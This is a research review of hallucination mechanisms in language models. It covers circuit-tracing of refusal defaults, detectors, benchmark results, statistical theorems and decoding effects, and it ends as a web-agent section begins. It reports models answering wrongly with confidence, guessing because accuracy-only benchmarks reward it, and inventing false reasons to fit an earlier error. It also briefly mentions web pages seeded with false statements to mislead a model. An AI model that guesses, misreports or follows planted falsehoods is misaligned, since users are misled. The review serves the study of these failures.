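The team calls the failure in the last two rows "context deafness". It supports the idea that feed-forward layers can store a fact strongly enough to block information from the prompt. But the model never had to read a code from the prompt during training, so it may have learned to ignore the context in this task. Ordinary training, by contrast, includes many passages that a model can predict better by using the context.

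When the prompt contradicted a firmly stored code, the model's first digit matched the stored code about 77% of the time. By the fifth digit, accuracy was close to chance, although the spread of the output probabilities hardly changed. An answer could therefore start by matching the stored code and then diverge from it without any sign of uncertainty.

To detect ignorance, Liang and colleagues averaged the model's final vectors for each known fact into a centre $m_i$ and measured the distance from a new vector $h$ to the nearest one:

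$$\delta = \min_i \|h - m_i\| .$$

Known entities had distances below 32 and unknown ones above 104, so a threshold separated them perfectly. A threshold on the spread of the output probabilities would have had to reject 99.5% of correct answers to catch every invention. Without added training, the distance also perfectly separated correct from false answers on 196 ordinary factual questions. It was much less useful for conflicts, where its AUC stayed below 0.75. In 96% of conflicts the nearest centre belonged to the right entity, so the model had the fact but did not reproduce it.

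The measurements are more convincing than the picture of valleys. A small distance may only mean that a question resembles the ones used to calculate the centres. Of 60 questions about unknown entities, 31 ended up in the region of another entity's code, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the vector wanders when the model doesn't know the answer. The method also needs a list of facts the model knows, which nobody has for open-ended use.

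### When the context is false

Most of these studies treat an answer from memory as the error because their documents are correct. Sun, Zang and colleagues selected accurate documents so that this would hold. But if a retrieved page gave a dangerous dose, strengthening the copying heads would make the model more likely to repeat it.

In the capitals experiment, "Warsaw" is the true answer and "London" only agrees with the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick point out that users sometimes want the model to follow the context, for example when it updates outdated knowledge or describes a hypothetical case. At other times the model should rely on memory, as when someone has hidden false statements in a web page to mislead it. The attention heads they found could shift the model toward either source, but those heads promoted place names and carried no general signal for truth. To choose well, a model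 would need to estimate how reliable the document is, and neither attention to its text nor the strength of a stored association provides that estimate.

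## A paper Andrej Karpathy did not write: when the check on whether to answer fails

If a user asks about a person who hardly appears in the training data, and the prompt gives no help, the model has no answer and should say so. To do that, some part of the network has to make the tokens of "I don't know" more likely than those of a guess. Researchers at Anthropic traced part of this check in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, and studied a false answer that the check failed to stop.

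### One name in two formats

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". They left out the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply, so the model continued the sentence as ordinary text. It wrote "Pickleball" and added a short description of the game. The model had no information about Batkin, but a sentence that begins like this usually goes on to name a sport, so during pretraining a random sport is a better prediction than an admission of ignorance.

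The researchers then restored the chat markers and asked the model to name Batkin's sport in one word. This time the model apologised and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues regard invention as a language model's natural behaviour, which later training discourages when the model writes as an assistant. They therefore looked for the parts of the model that prevent it.

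### A default that familiar names switch off

They used circuit tracing to graph how the model's features influenced the first token of the reply about Batkin. That token largely determines whether the model answers, because "I" begins the apology and the name of a sport begins an answer.

Two pathways compete at this token. Features related to sports raise the logits of sport names, while a group of "can't answer" features raises the logit of "I". In other texts, the "can't answer" features activate where the assistant corrects a user's premise or writes that it has too little information.

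The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that respond to almost any text in the chat format, so they appear to be on by default. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens them further. This group gets its input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, which suggests that any name activates the group unless something else prevents it.

When the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, who is famous, features related to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group. Every feature in that group was either weaker than on the Batkin prompt or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball".

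A toy version with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Let $k$ be the strength of the known-answer and known-entity features, and let $d$ be the default, which is 3 in a chat and 0 in plain text. The strength $u$ of the "unknown name" features and the strength $c$ of the "can't answer" features are then

$$u = \max(0,\;2-k), \qquad c = \max(0,\;d+u-k).$$

If the push towards an answer always has a strength of 3, the model declines whenever $c$ is greater than 3:

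| Prompt | d | k | u | c | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport, plain text | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | invents a sport |
| Batkin's sport, chat | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | declines |
| Jordan's sport, chat | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | "Basketball" |
| A half-familiar name, chat | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | answers |

In the last row, the known features are only a quarter as strong as for Jordan, but they lower $c$ enough for the model to answer. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model has the fact that the question asks for.

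### Changing the features in both directions

This kind of graph describes a sparse approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing features in the original model. On the Batkin prompt, they strengthened the known-answer and known-entity features. This weakened the "can't answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The reverse change had a less clear effect. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These words express uncertainty, but the model did not apologize as it had when asked about Batkin. The request for a one-word answer may be part of the reason.

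Contrary to the researchers' expectations, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline to name his sport. One possible reason is that the known features also inhibit the "can't answer" features directly. In the toy version, if we keep $k$ at 6 and force $u$ back up to 2, then $c = \max(0,\;3+2-6) = 0$. This would not explain the result if the researchers had pushed $u$ much higher than 2.

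To get interesting effects, Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their activity on the original prompts. If these features and connections made up the whole check, changes within their normal range should have been enough. The researchers conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. Like other experiments that use strong steering, these are better evidence that the features can control whether the model answers than that they usually do.

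### A familiar name and an unfamiliar fact

The Batkin error needed an intervention or an unusual format, but the researchers also examined an error that occurred in an ordinary chat. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that 2012 paper, which introduced the image-recognition network AlexNet.

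When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, the model declined. The "can't answer" features were active, with input from the chat format and from two features that seem to represent unknown names, while none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When the researchers artificially activated those "known answer" features, the model invented an answer about Batson too, and the effect grew with the strength of the activation.

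On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active without any intervention, although more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features, both inhibited groups became more active, and the model eventually declined to name a paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and that this weakened its default refusal, although it lacked the answer.

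The intervention supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. It shows that the model names a paper only while the known features are active. That is probably true of correct answers too, since suppressing these features also disrupted the answer "Basketball". The check failed only if the model had not learned any of Karpathy's papers, which the researchers assume.

Karpathy has written widely cited papers, so the model may have stored one of their titles. In that case, the check correctly allowed an answer, and the error came later, when the strong association between deep learning and AlexNet outweighed the stored title. That would be a selection error, like many of those that Yu, Cao and colleagues found in older models. Asking the model who wrote one of Karpathy's real papers would test this, since a correct reply would suggest that the check worked and recall failed.

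### The decision to answer and the content of the answer

On either reading, the title has to come from the feed-forward layers and attention heads that recall facts, not from the circuit. Strengthening the circuit's "known answer" features lets the model answer but doesn't supply the content. The same features are active for Jordan and, when the researchers switch them on, for Batkin and Batson, yet the model names a sport in one case and a paper in another.

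Karpathy's name is associated with deep learning, so once the reply has begun with "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", a famous paper from that field is a reasonable guess. The neurons that Chen, Quan and colleagues linked to false citations might contribute here, though nobody has looked for them in Claude. The model had no such associations for Batkin, so its choice of sport was close to random.

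The two faults need different repairs. Strengthening the "can't answer" features would make the model apologize instead of naming the AlexNet paper, but the user still wouldn't get a paper by Karpathy. The change would probably also make the model decline some questions it can answer about moderately well-known people. Teaching the model Karpathy's publications would correct this answer, but the check would be just as likely to fail for other names the model only partly recognizes.

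Familiarity also affects how convincing the error is. When a model has stored more about a person, the name more strongly suppresses the default of declining to answer, and the model has more material for a plausible guess. If the circuit works as described, false answers that get past the check will tend to be harder to spot than the answer that Batkin plays pickleball.

### Known entities in other models

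Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had found similar signals before the Anthropic study. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's internal vectors that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it knew. It could also make the model invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused.

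Ferrando and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the base model, yet the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat version. They infer that chat training took over an existing mechanism for recognising entities. This fits the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In plain text, a model may well represent Batkin's name as unfamiliar and still write "Pickleball", because the default of apologising when a name is unfamiliar depends on the chat format.

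Lindsey and colleagues write that their results corroborate this finding. The replication is useful because they used a different model and method, though it is based on a handful of names. It shows that the mechanism exists in a commercial model but does not measure how many of that model's errors come from it.

The two studies describe different effects of recognising a name. In the Anthropic graphs, recognition weakens the features that promote an apology. Ferrando and colleagues found that the directions they identified disrupt later attention heads, which normally carry an entity's attributes to the last token. The Anthropic method would miss this effect because it copies the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. If both effects occur in one model, the decision to answer and the content of the answer are not completely separate, because the signal for an unknown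 name would also reduce the facts that reach the last token.

The signal may not be equally clear in every model. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete perfectly separated known from unknown entities in a small Qwen model, but the detector that Gao, Chen and colleagues built from neurons did worse than guessing on invented things in a small Llama model. Gao and colleagues chose those neurons to detect false answers of any kind, so the Llama model may still have a separate signal for unknown names.

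### Wrong answers and abstentions in late 2026

The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often current models answer when they should decline, which these experiments do not measure. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models answer 3,000 private, open-answer questions without tools such as web search. The questions cover subjects including law, health, business and software.

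The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, divides the replies into correct answers ($C$), wrong answers ($W$), partial answers ($P$) and questions not attempted ($N$). With each expressed as a percentage of all questions, the accuracy is $C$ and the other two measures are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W+P+N}, \qquad \text{net score} = C - W .$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering partly. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is 57% of the 21% that it did not get right.

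Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures to work out the same breakdown for three other models. The columns for wrong and other replies, the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2 and the accuracy of Opus 5.5 are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate:

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
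|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly but was far from the best at declining to answer. Its accuracy was 31 percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, and it gave about six times as many wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny fraction of the usual size, had a hallucination rate of 8%, the third lowest on the results page. A model can evidently answer few questions correctly and still decline most of those it would get wrong.

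Changes between versions of a model support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four points. If the older model got 50% of the questions right, it would have got 46% wrong and left 4% unanswered or partly answered. The newer one would have got 54% right and about 23% wrong, and left most of the remaining 23% unanswered. Better knowledge could explain at most four points of the drop in wrong answers, so a greater readiness to decline would have to explain the other 19.

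The hallucination rate also varies within a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers, and the stored facts are presumably the same at both. More reasoning may have led the model to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined, as it did in the small DeepSeek model that attempted every trivia question when it reasoned first.

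None of this shows which part of the network failed. A wrong answer counts as a hallucination even if the model has firmly stored a false belief, and a check based on familiarity would not be expected to block that answer. The benchmark also includes models that reason at length, whereas Anthropic traced the first token of a direct reply. The 57% for Fable 5.2 measures behaviour and cannot be used to estimate how often a default-refusal circuit fails.

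Models have improved overall since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the benchmark, when all but three of the tested models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Easier questions do not explain the gain, since the October 2026 update removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered scores by an average of two points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The newest OpenAI models, however, have higher hallucination rates than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 50% on the updated questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If a new version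 correctly answers six of the questions the old one declined and still gets 20 wrong, the rate rises to 59%, or 20 out of 34. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so part of the increase may have come about this way.

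## Invented birthdays: what sampling adds and what it only reveals

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn.

Sampling causes a wrong birthday only if the model would have given the right one by always choosing the most probable token. If the model has no information about the date, always choosing that token would produce the same wrong birthday every time. Sampling makes the answer vary, which reveals that the model is guessing.

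### Producing valid statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to pretraining, when a base model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. A model that produces only valid statements must give errors almost no probability, so its probabilities could also be used to tell valid statements from errors. If a model's probabilities separate the two poorly, it must therefore produce some errors.

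To make this exact, let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. A classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Half of the test statements are valid ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors chosen at random. If $\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of this test that the classifier gets wrong, then the share of errors in the model's own output is

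$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the source. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability could improve its training score by rescaling their probabilities.

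Suppose the source mentions 100 people equally often and always gives their birthdays. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays and gives all 365 dates equal probability for the other 20 people. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors, so the threshold is 1/36,400. Each statement about the 20 unknown birthdays has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 20 true ones. These 20 true statements make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. With $\delta = 0$, the error rate must be at least 2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, so the bound is almost exact.

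The theorem assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible statements. It assumes nothing about tokens, attention or layers, so it would also apply to a model that did not write one word at a time. It explains why a base model guesses, but it can't identify which part of the network produces the guess.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate from the training data. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so that no pattern can help. There is only one way to write the answer, and the training text either gives it or admits ignorance. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and $s$ the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

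$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday.

The share $s$ comes from a method by Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. In a sample of ten birthday notices, four might be about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three private people. Three of the ten are one-offs, so Turing's method estimates a 30% chance that the next notice will be about someone new. The errors in the theorem come from the birthdays the model never saw, not from the one-offs. A model with a perfect memory would get every one-off right and still have to guess the unseen birthdays.

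Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The correction terms weaken this guarantee when there are fewer examples. With $s = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0$, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each entry in a film record, such as the director, from the entry before it. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. Calibration also worsened, which according to the theorem can offset some of the errors. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and hallucination fell by up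 to 40%. The exact relationship varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

The 2025 theorem extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or admissions of ignorance. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it is true. The 2025 theorem allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors, but still assumes that the training text contains only valid ones.

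A more serious limit is that many hallucinations concern facts that appear often in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede this about invented references in the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Authors publicise their work, so most publications should appear several times, and the theorem would allow a low error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This agrees with the finding that GPT-4.1's references became gradually more accurate as citation counts rose. The theorem gives a minimum for errors about unseen facts and does not cover errors in recalling facts the model saw.

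### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to abstain. For this reason OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. In it, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise writes "I don't know". The program never hallucinates, though it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Other arguments for inevitability rely on functions that no computer can compute. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts these arguments but disputes their practical importance.

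Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing largely because benchmarks reward it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", even a randomly guessed birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

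On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test penalises errors. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, an answer earns on average

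$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table gives percentages of all questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores:

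| Model | Correct | Correct with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The safeguard prevented many errors but lowered accuracy in every model, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason not to use it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where a modified version had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With a penalty of one point, the safeguard also improved the scores when the prompt did not mention the rule, so the penalty alone was enough to produce a gain.

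This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it does not show how much current models guess because developers pursue those scores. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions even though most benchmarks reward guessing. Stating the scoring rule also had limited effect on behaviour. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify how sure a model should be before it answers.

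### What temperature can and cannot change

If a token has a probability of $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

Suppose three dates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares them to give 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38:

| Temperature | Date A | Date B | Date C |
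|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

If A is the correct date, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces errors from 50% to 34%, and greedy decoding removes them. If B is correct, the same change raises errors from 70% to 76%, and greedy decoding is always wrong. A lower temperature makes the model more consistent, which improves accuracy only when the correct answer is already the most likely one.

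If the model assigns the same probability to all 365 dates, temperature has no effect, because it raises every probability to the same power and equal probabilities stay equal. Greedy decoding picks one date and sampling picks one at random, but either method gets only about three birthdays in 1,000 right. If the same question is asked three times, greedy decoding gives the same date each time, while sampling gives three different dates about 99% of the time.

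Greedy decoding also shows why poor calibration is not enough to prevent errors. In the example with 100 people, the model would give each of the 20 unknown birthdays a single date with complete certainty. That raises $\delta$ to about 0.2 and reduces the theorem's lower bound on the error rate to roughly zero, but the model would still be wrong about nearly all of the 20 and could avoid these errors only by abstaining.

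Real models do not assign equal probability to all dates, so temperature can have some effect even for unknown facts. Roig measured small and inconsistent effects for invented answers about documents, which fits this account.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use to detect confabulations, expresses as a number how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, and the score is

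$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c) .$$

Grouping by meaning prevents the method from mistaking different wordings for doubt, as three invented sets of ten answers show:

| Question | Answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" 4 times, "It's Paris" 3 times, "The capital is Paris" 3 times | 1.09 | 0 |
| A stranger's birthday | ten different dates | 2.30 | 2.30 |
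| Capital of Australia | "Sydney" 10 times | 0 | 0 |

The method correctly flags the birthday and accepts Paris. It also accepts Sydney, which is a consistent error of the kind that Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left out.

The two-answer safeguard is a minimal version of the same idea, and its results suggest how many errors repeated sampling can catch in stronger models. It removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. More samples might catch some of the remaining errors. In most of these, the model gave two matching wrong answers, or at least judged them to match.

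A model can give conflicting answers even when it has learned the fact. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the question. But if a model gives the right date in six of ten samples and a wrong one in the other four, it has probably learned something about the date. In the table above, the safeguard also discarded correct answers to 3 to 13% of the questions.

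### Confident errors about facts a model knows

If a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty, resampling will rarely expose the error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, in cases where the model also knew the right answer. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer once under greedy decoding and five more times at a temperature of 0.5.

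The team then asked the same questions after a short introduction. In one version, the user wrote like a child who needed help with a school project. In another, a student named Bob was taking a test that he only needed to pass, with a few spelling mistakes in the text. Under greedy decoding, the models now got some of the questions wrong. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most likely token and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10 to 40% of the errors were on the certain side of it.

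Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the tuned version about 20% had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

The confident errors were partly systematic. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets produced under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. Still, "knowing" here means answering reliably under one kind of prompt. The introduction about Bob also describes a mediocre student, so a model continuing the text may be imitating him rather than failing to recall the fact. This objection applies less to the child's request, which asks for correct help.

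Sampling cannot have caused any of these errors, because the team used greedy decoding. Changing the introduction was enough to make the wrong token the most probable one. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "delusion" for any false answer that a model gives with high confidence, whether or not it also encodes the right one, and reports that delusions are harder to remove than ordinary hallucinations.

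### A correct answer split between several spellings

Greedy decoding can itself produce an error when a correct answer has several possible first tokens. In an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, so about half of the probability went to tokens that could begin a correct name. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", which had the highest probability of any single token, at 0.312.

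Sampling at a temperature of 1 would have started a correct name more often than the wrong one. At a temperature of 0.5, the squared probabilities of the three correct tokens add up to 0.090, compared with 0.097 for "Mos", so the wrong answer would already be more likely. Lowering the temperature does harm here because it favours the most probable single token over the meaning with the highest total probability.

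To find out how common such cases are, Yeom and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models 3,000 short questions each and used greedy decoding throughout. They added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted answer. If a model gave these at least 20% and still answered wrongly, they called the error a commitment failure:

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Of these, wrong from the first token |
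|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |

Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often make mistakes about facts they have learned. About 80% of the cases in the table are weak evidence for this, because the model's first token could have begun the right answer and the error came later. If the answer is "Adam Smith" and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model had retrieved the economist's name. Errors that began with the first token are better evidence. They made up 3% of wrong answers in the smallest models and 10% in Llama-3.1-70B.

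Even among these, the split between spellings mostly affected small models and base models. In the largest tuned models, nearly all of the correct answer's probability was on one token, but a wrong token had about 1.5 times as much. The wrong token's probability averaged 0.33 in the smallest tuned Llama model and 0.49 in the largest, while in the base models it stayed near 0.3. Instruction tuning seems to make large models put more probability on their top token, whether it is right or wrong, which agrees with what Simhi and colleagues found for Mistral.

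The team also found that in Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable correct token had an average probability of 0.26 in first-token errors and 0.78 in correct answers. Part of this gap follows from the definition of an error, because a correct token that is less probable than another token cannot have a probability above 0.5.

Yeom and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of tokens that begin the same answer before choosing one. This would help in the Saint Basil's Cathedral case but not when a single wrong token is more probable than all the correct ones combined. They tested neither this method nor sampling.

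### How an early error affects later tokens

A model generates each token from all the earlier ones, so the probability of a whole answer is

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) .$$

A wrong token can change the probabilities of every token after it. Suppose the right answer to a question is "Yes", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. It then gives a false reason 90% of the time after "No" and 5% of the time after "Yes". Overall, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 30.5%, of its answers contain a false reason, and nearly nine tenths of these follow "No". The false reason may be by far the most probable continuation of "No", even though the error began when sampling picked the less probable first word.

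*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in ChatGPT and GPT-4. On three sets of questions, the models often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When tested on these mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models therefore had the information to reject many of the claims, but produced them to fit what they had already written. According to Sun, Gai and colleagues, repeated wrong answers in the context strengthen the association with the false outcome.

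Models that reason before answering have less need to commit to an answer in the first word. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three D's in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. According to Kalai and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably gets such counts right by spelling the word out and checking each letter. Spelling the word out helps prevent an early error, but R1's success does not show that a model can recover after making one.

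The evidence on whether models recover from their errors is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 withdrew its claim about the seahorse emoji, while ChatGPT's voice mode stood by its miscount of the e's in "seventeen". Reasoning also gives a model more room to elaborate on an error. In *The Character of Confabulation*, the small reasoning model answered 29% of the questions with confident, elaborate inventions. None of these results measures how often the models of late 2026 correct themselves. A direct test would insert a wrong token early in a model's reasoning and count how often its final answer is still right.

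### When the draw itself is the cause

A random draw causes an error when the right token was the most probable one but the model drew another, as with "Spain" in the fado example. To confirm this in a real case, an investigator would rerun the model with greedy decoding from just before the first wrong token. Starting later could give a misleading result, because once the error is in the context, the tokens that follow it may be the most probable ones.

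The two-answer test gives a rough idea of how often a draw could matter in strong models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard discarded correct answers to about 10% of the questions because the second answer seemed to disagree. A wrong answer followed by a correct one should be about equally common. Since 28% of Gemini's single answers were wrong, a second attempt would have been right for about a third of them. The same calculation gives 28% of the wrong answers for Grok 4, 16% for GPT-5 and 10% for Claude Opus 4.5.

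These figures are approximate, because the model may misjudge whether its answers agree, and a second attempt can also miss an answer that the model usually gets right. They do not show that the right answer was the more probable one in each case. But most of the errors came from questions that the models would probably have got wrong again.

Sampling can do more harm in long answers, where a model makes many draws. If an answer contains 20 tokens that must be correct, and the right token has a probability of 95% each time, sampling at a temperature of 1 gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. If a single wrong token has the other 5% each time, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that 36% to about 95%, and greedy decoding always gets all 20 right.

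## A web agent that clicks buttons that do not exist: an error with no single origin

A web agent is a program that lets a language model operate a website. At each step the model reads a description of the page and writes an action, such as a click, which the program carries out. Sometimes the model names an element that is not on the page. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using probes, steering, patching, the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder. They could often predict the error and prevent it, but did not find a single place where it begins.

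### A search box that was not on the list

The team ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. For each page, a program listed the available actions, each with a selector, the string that identifies an element. The prompt told the model in capital letters to choose only from this list and to leave the selector unchanged. The model wrote a one-sentence thought and then an action. Across 300 episodes of up to ten steps each, it wrote 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list.

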